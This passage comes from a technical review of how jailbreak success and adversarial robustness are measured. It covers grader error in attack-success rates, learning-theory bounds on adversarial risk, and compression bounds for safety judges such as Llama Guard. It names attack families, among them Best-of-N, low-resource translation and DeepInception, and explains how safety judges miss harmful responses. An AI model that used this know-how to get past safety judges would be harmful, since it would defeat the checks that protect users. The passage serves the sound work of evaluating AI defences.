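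Near-chance accuracy is unlikely to hold for jailbreak responses in general. To save labelling effort, the researchers kept only responses that a first grader had flagged as harmful. This removed the easy refusals, along with any successes the first grader had missed. The result does show that graders can share mistakes, so a second grader may not help much when the first has wrongly flagged a response.

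The audit also found that false positives disproportionately inflated the measured success of Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt and keeps the response a grader rates most harmful. Each attempt gives the grader another chance to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of failures as successes would credit an attack with success on 39.5% of requests after 50 failed attempts at each.

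Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shows how much an attack family's measured success rate can depend on the grader. They ran eight attacks on three models, with 50 requests per model. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a keyword check for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a fine-tuned classifier, and 2.7% according to a Qwen3 model with StrongREJECT's instructions. The attack ranked first under the first two graders and last under the third. When the team read 50 of the responses, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

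The classifier did not always report a higher success rate than the Qwen3 grader. For DeepInception, which hides the request inside nested fictional scenes, the classifier reported no successes, while Qwen3 reported a 37.3% success rate. Without human labels for each response, we can't tell from these figures which grader was right, or whether the two were applying different definitions of success.

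Differences like these can create or hide a gap between seen and held-out families. In the hypothetical cases below, the grader catches 80% of successes in every family, but its FPR is 2% for some families and 12% for others.

| Case | Family | True ASR | FPR | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap | Seen | 5% | 2% | 5.9% |
| False gap | Held-out | 5% | 12% | 15.4% |
| Hidden gap | Seen | 5% | 12% | 15.4% |
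| Hidden gap | Held-out | 15% | 2% | 13.7% |

In the first case, the defence works equally well against both families but appears to generalise badly. In the second, attacks from the held-out family succeed three times as often, but the reported rates make the defence look slightly better against them.

A correction that uses the same error rates for both families can increase the error. With an average FPR of 7%, the false gap in the first case grows from 9.5 to 13 percentage points, because the correction divides the difference by TPR − FPR (Youden's J), here 0.73. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, analyses the same problem for comparisons between models. The bias from sharing error rates grows in proportion to 1/J. In a test on biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In one biology comparison, the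 shared correction produced a confidence interval entirely below zero when the true difference was positive.

Lee and colleagues' correction allows the true success rate to differ between the calibration and test sets, but requires the TPR and FPR to stay the same. A new attack family may well change both. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each group and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. Sharing error rates between groups requires an interval that includes zero, but this is not sufficient, because with a small calibration sample the interval may include zero even when the groups differ.

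Correcting the grader for a held-out family requires people to label some of the responses to its attacks. The family still counts as held out if the developer uses those labels only for this correction, and not to train or adjust the defence.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a simpler correction, multiplying the reported ASR by the grader's precision. This removes false positives but does not add back missed successes. Precision also depends on how common success is. The HarmBench grader's precision was 53% on a set in which 22% of responses were successes, but it would drop to 7% at a true ASR of 2%. Multiplying the reported 21.8% by the original precision would then give 11.5%, nearly six times the true rate. The method therefore needs a new precision estimate for each attack and model. The researchers also released a set of requests whose responses are easier to grade. A bound computed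 on these would be more trustworthy, but it would cover only such requests.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities worth comparing, which in practice usually means the same population of requests, number of attempts and definition of success. As an analogy for a mismatch, they give a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The second, measurement validity, requires the test requests and the grader's verdicts to measure those quantities accurately.

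The requests themselves can fail this second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests on political activities in a published set that was supposed to contain requests that break providers' rules. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

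Comparing two systems' attack success rates (ASRs) can mislead even when the same grader scores both and is equally accurate on each. In one example, both systems have a true ASR of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each. Its true and false positive rates are 90% and 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second, so the expected reported ASRs are 60% and 46%. In one published evaluation, the ranking of two models depended on the grader. A rule-based grader gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT grader gave them 64% and 36%.

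Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on the Vicuna model reversed when they changed the number of responses allowed per request. Repeatedly rewriting the request succeeded on 64% of requests with a limit of 25 responses, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with a limit of one. When both were limited to five, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

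Both teams recommend defining success precisely and checking the grader against human labels for each kind of attack. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend reporting results at several attempt limits and sending the unmodified requests the same number of times as the attack. They advise against using the same model to guide an attack and grade it, though their own Qwen3 grader also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, and under its grading that attack had the highest average ASR of the eight.

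## Bounds on adversarial error computed from training data

The counting bounds apply only to a fixed model tested on examples not used to train it. A developer who wants to train on all the available data needs a bound that stays valid when computed from the training examples. The bounds below assume that the attacker is permitted the same changes in deployment as in training, so they limit only the sample gap.

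### Why choosing a model breaks the counting bound

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 image classifiers, each with a true failure rate of 10% under attack, and tests them all on the same 300 images. A typical classifier fails on about 30. If the classifiers' results are independent, the one with the fewest failures will typically fail on about 15. For 15 failures in 300, the exact binomial formula gives a 95% upper limit of 7.6%, which is below the true rate. The formula is valid for a classifier chosen before testing, but it fails here because the developer used the failure counts to choose which classifier to report.

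One repair is to divide δ by 1,000, just as a developer would divide it when testing several attacks. This raises the limit for 15 failures to 11.7%, which covers the true rate. With Hoeffding's inequality, the same argument gives a formula that holds for every model f in a finite set H, with probability at least 1 − δ:

L(f) ≤ empirical L(f) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of candidate models, and ln|H| is the complexity penalty. The formula also holds for adversarial risk, because the worst-case loss is still between 0 and 1 and the number of candidates doesn't depend on the attacker.

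Training a neural network means choosing among all the possible settings of its weights. A network with 4.8 million weights of 32 bits each has so many settings that ln|H| is about 106 million. With 60,000 training images, the formula would limit the error rate to about 3,000%. A useful bound needs a better measure of complexity than the number of settings. (Description-length bounds use the size of the compressed model instead.)

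### How the worst case changes VC bounds

The oldest alternative is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number d of inputs that the models in a class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on n-dimensional inputs, it is n + 1. Without an attacker, the sample gap is at most of order √(d/m), up to a logarithmic factor, for every model in the class at once. The bound therefore still holds when a developer chooses the model with the lowest training error.

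This can fail under attack. A model fails on x if it is wrong anywhere in N(x), the set of permitted versions of x, and these failures can form far more patterns than the labels do. Suppose m images have large sets N(x) that don't overlap, and the class contains one model for each subset of the images. Each model errs at one point in N(x) for each image in its subset and nowhere else, and no two models err at the same point. The VC dimension of this class is 1, because two points could show all four combinations of right and wrong only if two different models erred at one of them. Yet the failures on the m images show all 2^m patterns, so for any training set drawn from these images, some model has no failures on the training images and fails on all the others.

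Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, recounts a 2019 theorem about classes of classifiers with VC dimension 1. For some of these classes, no learning method that must output a member of the class can reliably find a robust classifier, even when the class contains a perfectly robust one. Ordinary adversarial training approximates such a method because it searches one architecture for the weights with the lowest worst-case training error.

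The usual argument still works if N(x) has at most k members, but the number of examples needed grows by a factor of about log k. A small colour image has 3,072 values. If each can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, k can be as large as 17^3072, and its natural logarithm is about 8,700.

### The optimal rates of 2026

A vote among many models can get around this problem. In the construction above, each model errs at a different point in N(x), so almost all of them are right at any one altered image. Montasser used this idea in August 2026. His method draws many random samples from the training data, trains a model on each to minimise the worst-case training error, and takes a majority vote. If the class contains a perfectly robust model, the number of examples needed grows linearly with d, whereas the best earlier bound grew exponentially.

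In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reported an independent proof that also gives the optimal rate when no model in the class is perfect. With probability at least 1 − δ, their voting method satisfies

L(vote) ≤ L* + C · [ √( L* · (d + ln(1/δ)) / m ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / m ]

where L* is the lowest adversarial risk of any model in the class and C is a constant that is the same for every problem.

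"Optimal" refers to how the bound grows with d, m and δ. Known lower bounds for learning without an attacker already have the same form, so no method can do better by more than a constant factor across all data distributions and threat models. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness requires no extra data in this worst-case sense. It can still require more data for a particular distribution or with a particular training method. Their theorem also does not specify a value for C.

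One step of the proof gives an explicit constant. The method trains each voter on a random subset that includes each example with probability one half. Suppose the class contains a perfectly robust model, and the vote among models trained without example i is wrong at some altered version z of that example. Then at least half of those models are wrong at z, while every model trained with i is right there. The voters' errors therefore carry information about which examples each voter left out. A class with a small VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of error patterns, too few to carry much of this information. Hanneke and Shaeiri deduce that the vote can fail on at most 60d of the m examples when they are left out, so the expected adversarial risk is at most about 60d/m.

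For a linear classifier that sorts 3,072-value images into two groups, d is 3,073. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the bound is about 370%. It falls below 100% at around 184,000 images and reaches 10% at 1.8 million. It also assumes a perfectly robust linear classifier, which almost certainly doesn't exist for these images. The factor of 60 comes from a deliberately simple proof and could probably be lower. But even with a factor of 1, a class with a VC dimension of one million would need more than a million examples before the bound fell below 100%.

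The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to a network from a single training run. Montasser proved that for some classes, any method that learns only through such training runs needs at least d* of them, however much data it has. Here d* is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of models and inputs swapped, and it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. For linear classifiers d* is about the same as d, so his method would train on the order of 3,000 models for the images above. Both methods need to know N(x) in advance. Learning without that knowledge is a separate problem that belongs with the discussion of adaptive attackers.

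### The PAC-Bayes inequality

The VC dimension depends on every model that training could have produced. A PAC-Bayes penalty depends instead on how far training moved from its starting point. The developer fixes a distribution over models, Q₀, before seeing the data for the bound. Training then produces another distribution, Q, and each prediction comes from a model drawn at random from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q at once:

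kl( empirical L(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√m/δ) ] / m

L(Q) is the average true error of models drawn from Q, and empirical L(Q) is their average error on the m examples. KL(Q‖Q₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty for learning. It is zero if Q equals Q₀, and it grows as Q concentrates on models that had little probability under Q₀. The logarithm is the price of holding with confidence 1 − δ. The small kl on the left is the same divergence between two biased coins:

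kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

The upper limit on L(Q) is the largest p for which the inequality still holds. A simpler version is easier to read but looser:

L(Q) ≤ empirical L(Q) + √( [ KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√m/δ) ] / (2m) )

With 5,000 examples, a training error of 1%, a divergence of 100 and δ = 5%, the simpler version gives a limit of 11.4% and the original gives 4.6%. If the divergence were 10,000, the simpler version would be vacuous and the original would give 87%.

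In many applications, Q₀ and Q are normal distributions centred on the weights w₀ and w, with the same standard deviation σ for every weight. The divergence is then ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²), which is small if the trained weights stay close to w₀ or if the network still works with a lot of noise in its weights. Developers can reduce the distance by training Q₀ on one part of the data and computing the bound on the rest.

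The inequality also holds for the worst-case loss. But using it requires computing the worst-case training error, and running an attack gives only a lower bound on that error.

### Bounds from the size of the weights

Most networks in use have fixed rather than random weights, and theorists have tried to bound their sample gap using the size of the weights. One approach uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a class can match random plus and minus signs on the training inputs. If the class contains a model to match almost any set of signs, a low training error is weak evidence of low error on new data.

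For a linear classifier, moving each of n input features by up to ε lowers the score for the correct class by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has Euclidean length at most W, this adds at most εW√n / (2√m) to the Rademacher complexity, where m is the number of training examples. The extra term shrinks with more data but grows with the number of pixels. Deep networks have no such simple formula for the worst change. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) reports that researchers who tried this approach on deep networks resorted to substitutes for the adversarial loss.

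Xiao and colleagues started from a PAC-Bayes proof for ordinary error. That proof adds a little noise to the weights and shows that the network's outputs barely change, so the guarantee for random networks carries over to the fixed one. Under attack, changing the weights also changes which altered image is worst, and the combined effect on the output can be large. An earlier proof for particular attacks avoided this problem by assuming that the loss gradient never gets close to zero. Without that assumption, its bound is infinite.

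The 2023 proof follows the margin instead, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Take the altered image at which the original network has its smallest margin, and give the same image to the noisy network. The two margins there differ only by the usual effect of the noise. The noisy network's smallest margin can't be higher than its margin at this image. Swapping the two networks gives the same limit in the other direction, so the smallest margin is about as stable as any other. The resulting bound on the sample gap is

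O( √( [ (B + ε)² D² h ln(Dh) Φ + ln(Dm/δ) ] / (γ²m) ) )

Here B is the largest Euclidean length of an input, ε is the largest permitted change, D is the number of layers and h is the largest layer width. The training error in this bound counts an image as a failure unless its margin stays above γ for every permitted change. Φ is the spectral complexity:

Φ = ( ∏ ‖Wᵢ‖₂² ) · Σ ( ‖Wᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖₂² )

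The spectral norm ‖Wᵢ‖₂ is the largest factor by which layer i can stretch its input, and the Frobenius norm ‖Wᵢ‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. With no attacker, ε is zero and the formula becomes the earlier bound on ordinary error.

The product over layers can make the bound very large. If each of 19 layers can triple the length of its input, the product alone multiplies the bound by more than a billion. Xiao and colleagues computed the bounds for VGG-19, a standard 19-layer image network, and compared them with the measured gaps between training and test error. A bound of 1 corresponds to a gap of 100 percentage points.

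| Dataset | Gap without attack | Bound without attack | Gap under attack | Bound under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 9.67% | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 51.41% | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | 3.41 × 10¹¹ | 78.82% | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

All six bounds are vacuous. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples. With everything else unchanged, the CIFAR-10 bound under attack would fall below 1 only with around 10²⁶ training images.

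A vacuous bound could still help explain why the sample gap is so much larger under attack. Xiao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training increases spectral complexity, and that this probably accounts for much of the difference. Their figures support this only weakly. From MNIST to CIFAR-100, the ratio of the bound with an attack to the bound without one rises from 2.4 to 49, while the same ratio for the measured gaps falls from 8.6 to 3.3.

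They also extend the theorem to threat models other than small changes in pixel values. The formula stays the same except that the greatest length of any permitted input replaces B + ε. The penalty may therefore be nearly the same for two very different threat models, but the developer has to compute the training error separately for each.

### Averaging over sampled perturbations

In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) obtained non-vacuous bounds by replacing adversarial risk with two quantities that are easier to bound. For each image, they define a probability distribution over permitted perturbations. The averaged risk is the probability that a single perturbation drawn from this distribution causes an error. The averaged-max risk is stricter and measures the probability that at least one of n sampled perturbations does. Both can be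 computed from samples, and neither can exceed the adversarial risk.

Their classifier is a weighted vote among decision trees. Training has two steps:

1. On about 7,000 images, they train the trees and an initial set of voting weights, Q₀, against attacked images.
2. On another 5,000 images, they keep the trees fixed and adjust only the voting weights, to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound itself.

The perturbations for the bound come from attacking the initial vote. The main attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss while staying within the permitted set. In the main experiments, that set is all changes of Euclidean length at most 1. After 20 steps, Viallard and colleagues add each of 100 samples of slight random noise to the result separately, which gives 100 perturbed copies of each image. The penalty still depends on the number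 of images (5,000) rather than the number of copies (500,000), because copies of one image are not independent.

The models distinguished two handwritten digits from MNIST or two types of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The table gives the digit results for models trained against the same noisy attack, with each tree's output rounded to one of the two classes. The test sets had about 2,000 images, and δ was 5%.

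| Digits | Averaged risk on test images | Bound on averaged risk | Test error under plain PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| 5 and 6 | 4.5% | 15.7% | 5.7% |
| 4 and 9 | 11.1% | 36.0% | 14.8% |

The bounds are a little over three times the measured risk, partly because they include a factor of 2. The theorem bounds the average error of the individual trees, and the trees' vote can be wrong up to twice as often. For the averaged-max risk, the tightest bounds on the same three tasks were 13.7%, 21.8% and 41.4%.

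Counting failures on images not used for training would have given a much tighter limit. If the initial vote for 1 and 7 also had an error of 2.1%, and the 5,000 images had served only as a test set, the exact binomial limit would have been about 2.5%. The PAC-Bayes bound lets the developer train on those images too, but here the training only adjusted the voting weights.

Viallard and colleagues bound an averaged risk, which is smaller than ordinary adversarial risk, so an upper limit on the average may not hold for ordinary adversarial risk. They nevertheless describe their bounds as non-vacuous guarantees on that risk, and point out that the bounds lie above the error under plain PGD. Their appendix contains counterexamples. For one model that classified 4s and 9s and was trained only with random noise, the bound was 31.6% for the noisy version of IFGSM, another attack that follows the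 gradient in repeated steps. Plain IFGSM caused errors on 44.2% of the test images.

In the other direction, they do prove that the adversarial risk is at most the averaged risk plus the total variation distance (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the sampled perturbed images and the worst-case ones. However, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) object in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* that this distance is very hard to estimate in practice.

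### What "any kind of attacks" covers

The bounds in the 2021 paper apply only to the distribution of perturbations that the developer chooses in advance. The abstract describes them as "valid for any kind of attacks", which is true in the sense that the theorem works for any distribution the developer might choose. In an appendix, Viallard and colleagues state that the distribution "must be defined a priori". It can depend on the initial vote, which is why they attack that vote to generate the perturbations, but not on the final voting weights, which the developer learns from the same images. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who studies the finished model and targets its particular weaknesses.

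The bound also has to be recalculated for each new attack. For the 1-and-7 model trained against noisy PGD, the bound was 6.5% under noisy PGD and 4.3% under noisy IFGSM. The 4.3% figure comes from running noisy IFGSM on the 5,000 images and can't be derived from the 6.5% figure.

A developer can cover a list of T attacks at once by replacing δ with δ/T, which adds only ln T to the numerator of the penalty. For 20 attacks and 5,000 images, this increases the penalty only slightly. But the bound covers only the attacks on the list, and the developer has to run each one on the training images, so the theorem gives no limit for a held-out attack family.

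### Certifying the training error with random noise

Mustafa and colleagues bound the adversarial risk itself, for Euclidean changes up to a chosen radius R. Their bound requires an upper limit on the worst-case training error, which they get from randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier labels many copies of an image, each with normally distributed noise added, and returns the most common prediction. The noisy copies of two nearby images have largely overlapping distributions, so a small change to the image can't much alter the share of predictions each class receives.

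Suppose the winning class has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ. The prediction then cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

σ · z(p)

where z(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 takes a probability of 84.1%, and a radius of 1 takes 97.7%.

Mustafa and colleagues count a training image as a failure if the prediction is wrong or if they cannot certify the prediction out to radius R. Some of these images would withstand every permitted attack, so this certified error is at least as high as the worst-case error. Using it in the PAC-Bayes inequality gives a valid upper bound on adversarial risk.

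They first train Q₀ on part of the data (50% for MNIST and 70% for CIFAR-10). They then train Q on the remaining images, using PGD to find damaging perturbations and keeping the divergence from Q₀ small. To compute the certificate, they draw 300 networks from Q. For each network and image, they use 100 noisy copies of the image to identify the likely most common predicted class and another 10,000 to compute a lower bound on its probability. Training and certification on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors.

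The MNIST network had about 4.8 million weights and the CIFAR-10 network about 41 million. The main experiments used σ = 0.5 and training against changes of length up to 1. Mustafa and colleagues plot the results as curves over a range of radii and give no table of values. They report non-vacuous bounds on both datasets, barely above the certified error on test images. Certified error is also an upper limit, so the true adversarial risk could be well below both.

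It is also unclear how much the bound allows for the chance that the 300 sampled networks are better than the average network in Q. The theorem in the main text divides this allowance by the number of images, but the appendix version divides it by the number of networks, as the argument requires. If the certified error were 30%, the allowance alone would raise it to about 31% under the main-text version and 39% under the appendix version. Mustafa and colleagues don't state which version they plotted.

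In their other experiments, dropping the penalty on the divergence improved the training error but made the bounds vacuous. When they did not train Q₀ on data first, the CIFAR-10 network did no better than random guessing. With σ = 0.25, the bounds were better against small changes but collapsed at radii of about 0.7 and above. This is partly due to the sampling, because even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the method can't certify a radius much above 0.8 at that noise level.

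On CIFAR-10, the error of unsmoothed networks under PGD was higher than the certified error of smoothed networks. PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case error and the certificate gives an upper bound, so the smoothed networks were more robust on those images.

Unlike the bound on averaged risk, this guarantee covers every attack within the radius. But it applies only to the randomised, smoothed classifier, not to a single ordinary network with the average weights of Q.

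## Compression bounds for language models and safety judges

In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks whether theorists can give a "PAC-Bayes or compressive bound on remaining jailbreak probability". Such a bound would limit the share of jailbreak attempts that still succeed after training. The institute raises the question when discussing models that check their own output, and it knew of no earlier work on it. A 2026 result comes close, but it limits the error of a safety judge, not the success of attacks on the model that answers.

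### Why a short description gives a small penalty

Instead of dividing δ equally among the candidate models, a developer can give simpler models a larger share. Suppose that every possible model has a description in bits, and that no description is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−B) over all these descriptions is at most 1, where B is the length of each. The developer can therefore give a model with a B-bit description the share δ · 2^(−B), and the shares add up to at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for every model h at once,

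L(h) ≤ empirical L(h) + √( (B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

where m is the number of training examples. This is also a PAC-Bayes bound in which Q₀ favours short descriptions and Q puts all its weight on one model. It therefore applies to a single fixed network.

Recording 792 yes-or-no training labels takes at most 792 bits, so a model with a million-bit description could store them all and get every one right without learning anything that carries over to new cases. An 80-bit description is too short to store them, so good results on the 792 examples are unlikely to be a coincidence.

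The description only has to cover what the developer learned from these examples. Anything fixed beforehand adds no bits, even billions of pretrained weights. An 80-bit change to such a network has a penalty of about 55, compared with the 106 million from counting every setting of a much smaller network.

### From a frozen judge to an 80-bit adaptor

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied this idea to safety judges that developers adapt to new data. The usual way to adapt a large model cheaply is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Even this takes far too many bits for a useful bound, so Lamb and colleagues used a much smaller adaptor, which they call LoRA-GT. For Llama Guard 3 8B, a judge with 32 layers, the smallest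 version works as follows:

1. They freeze the judge's original weights.
2. They train one number v for each layer. It sets the size of a fixed random change to that layer's weight matrices: W = W₀ + v · UΣPVᵀ. Here W₀ is the original matrix, U, Σ and V describe its four strongest directions, and P is a random matrix that a computer can regenerate from a stored seed.
3. They round each of the 32 numbers to −s, 0 or s, which takes two bits per number. All layers share the scale s, which takes 16 bits. The total is 80 bits. With a separate scale for each layer, as in an earlier method, it would be 576.
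4. They run a standard compression program on the result and keep whichever version is shorter.
5. They measure the error of the rounded judge on the same examples they trained it on, and compute the bound.

The bound is the PAC-Bayes inequality with a slightly different logarithm:

kl( empirical L(h) ‖ L(h) ) ≤ [ B ln 2 + ln( (2 + √(2m)) / δ ) ] / m

For an 80-bit adaptor, B is 91, because recording the description's length takes another 11 bits. With 792 examples and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is (63.1 + 6.7) / 792 = 0.088. The judge's true error is then at most 8.4% if it makes no errors on the training examples, and at most 26.9% if it is wrong on 10% of them.

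These figures leave out the random seed, one bit for whether the developer used compression, and a few bits for which configuration the developer picked. Adding 20 bits would raise the two limits to 10.0% and 28.9%.

The frozen judge must not have seen the 792 examples during its earlier training. Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap, but their datasets are public, so it is hard to rule out.

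### Bounds and test errors on four datasets

Lamb and colleagues tested five judges on four datasets. The judges were Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. Egida consists of jailbreak attempts against ten open-weight models, and five people labelled each response. OpenAI Moderation contains only prompts, Aegis contains whole conversations, and BeaverTails contains responses from a single model, Alpaca-7B.

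They computed bounds on two losses, the share of wrong labels and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label. LoRA-GT had the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of judge, dataset and loss, and standard LoRA had a vacuous bound in every one. The table shows the share of wrong labels, with ranges across the five judges.

| Dataset | Training examples | Standard LoRA, test error | LoRA-GT, test error | LoRA-GT, bound |
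|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the bound fell from 100% with standard LoRA to between 16.9% and 22.6% with LoRA-GT. The bound was tight for the largest Qwen3Guard model, at 16.9% compared with a test error of 16.2%. On Egida, the only dataset made up of jailbreak attempts, the bounds were at least about twice the test error.

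Standard LoRA's bounds were vacuous even with 300,000 training examples because its model descriptions took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Even the shortest description used more than two bits per example, enough to store every label.

But the judges with vacuous bounds were more accurate. In every row of the table, standard LoRA had a lower test error than LoRA-GT. Lamb and colleagues found that ranking the adaptors by description length gave the same order as ranking them by bound in 39 of 40 cases, and they take this as evidence about how complexity affects generalisation. This evidence is weak, because description length is part of the formula for the bound. The test errors suggest that, at these sizes, the adaptors with longer descriptions learned more that carried over to new data.

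Rounding creates a similar conflict between training error and the penalty. Across 60 LoRA-GT adaptors, rounding to two bits raised training error by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while rounding to four bits raised it by 0.4 points. Two bits still gave tighter bounds on average on the two small datasets, where each extra bit adds more to the penalty, but four bits did better on the two large ones.

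### Comparison with a held-out test

A developer with 792 labelled examples could instead train on 713 and hold out 79. If the judge got eight of the 79 wrong, the exact binomial upper limit on its error rate would be 17.5%, well below the 26.9% that the compression bound gives for an error of 10%. Four errors on only 40 held-out examples would still give a limit of about 21%. Holding out a tenth of the data would probably do little harm to an adaptor with only 32 numbers.

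Lamb and colleagues compared the compression bound with a held-out bound, holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. The compression bound was tighter when they held out very little, by as much as 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out bound became the tighter of the two when they held out about 10% on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other. They used a somewhat looser formula for the held-out bound than the exact binomial one, which would probably make it the tighter bound at smaller held-out fractions.

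A held-out test can also give a useful limit on the error of the more accurate judge. On Egida's 196 test examples, the smallest Qwen3Guard model had an error of 8.7% with standard LoRA and 16.8% with LoRA-GT. The standard LoRA result is the best of six configurations on those examples, so a fair limit has to divide δ by six, which gives an exact limit of about 15%. The compression bound is 100% for standard LoRA and 36.7% for the less accurate LoRA-GT.

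Another option is to leave the judge unadapted and use all 792 examples as a test set. If the judge were wrong on 17% of them, the upper limit on its error rate would be 19.4%. An 80-bit adaptor would have to cut the error on those examples to about 5% for a compression bound to give the same limit.

The main advantage of the compression bound is that it lets the developer train on every example and still choose between configurations afterwards. But the configuration with the tightest bound can be a worse judge. For the smaller Llama Guard model on Egida, choosing by the bound selected an adaptor with a bound of 39% and a test error of 20.4%. Choosing by the error on a held-out tenth of the data selected a longer adaptor with a bound of 57% but a test error of 16.8%. Averaged over the four datasets, the difference in test error was small, at 21.7% when choosing by the bound and 20.9% when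 choosing by held-out error.

### From judge error to missed attacks

A judge's error rate is not an attack success rate (ASR). It mixes harmful cases that the judge misses with harmless ones that it flags. If a share π of cases is harmful, the error rate is

R = π × (share of harmful cases missed) + (1 − π) × (share of harmless cases flagged)

Every error the judge makes could be a missed harmful case, so a bound on its overall error rate R only limits the share of harmful cases it misses to R/π, where π is the fraction of cases that are harmful. If R is at most 16.9% and half of all cases are harmful, the judge might miss up to 34% of the harmful ones. If only 10% of cases are harmful, the bound does not rule out the judge missing all of them, because a judge that labels everything safe has an error rate of exactly π, which is 10% here.

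R does limit the ASR of a system that blocks every response the judge flags, provided the cases are jailbreak attempts. An attempt then succeeds only if the model gives a harmful response and the judge misses it. Each miss is an error by the judge, so the share of attempts that succeed is at most R. For the five judges on Egida, the limits are between 36.0% and 39.5%. These limits are useful only if the models would have given harmful responses to a larger share of attempts without the judge.

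A developer who cares mainly about missed attacks can compute the bound on the harmful examples alone. If half of the 792 examples were harmful and the judge missed 10% of those, the bound on the share of attacks missed would be about 36% for an 80-bit adaptor. If the developer instead bounded the error on all 792 examples, starting from an overall error of 10%, and divided that bound by the harmful share π, the result would be 54%.

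What counts as harmful also depends on the dataset. In Aegis, a conversation is unsafe if either the prompt or the response breaks the rules, so a judge can make an error even when the model refused. Only the Egida and BeaverTails bounds are about harmful responses.

### A pretraining bound and an argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) applied PAC-Bayes theory to the model that answers, as part of an argument that developers cannot prevent jailbreaks. They split each prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker can change the query but not the concept. They assume that the concept alone determines which responses are possible, while the query affects only how likely each one is.

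Their first theorem is about pretraining. The loss is the total variation distance between the model's distribution of responses and the true distribution that the model is learning to imitate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on new prompts exceeds the average loss on the training prompts by at most

ϱ = √( [ KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(1/δ) ] / (2m) )

where m is the number of distinct prompts in the training text. If a share α of prompts has a harmful concept, the average loss on those prompts is at most (training loss + ϱ)/α. A low limit here is bad news for safety, because it means that the model closely imitates the harmful text in its training data.

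Su and colleagues call this bound non-vacuous, based on a rough estimate that the divergence is about equal to the number of weights, up to 1 billion, and that m is more than 10 billion. If the divergence is exactly 1 billion and m is exactly 10 billion, ϱ is 22%. But the bound for harmful prompts divides ϱ by α, so it is vacuous unless α is above 22%, even with no training loss. The only figure they cite for α is 0.2%, from the Llama 2 developers' analysis of their training text. They argue that this figure is far too low, but the true share would have to be more than 100 times higher for the bound to be non-vacuous.

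The divergence estimate also has problems. It sets the spread of Q₀ from the trained weights, although the theorem requires Q₀ to be independent of the training data. It also assumes random noise on every weight, with a standard deviation equal to 71% of the weight's size. A language model with that much noise would probably have a high training loss.

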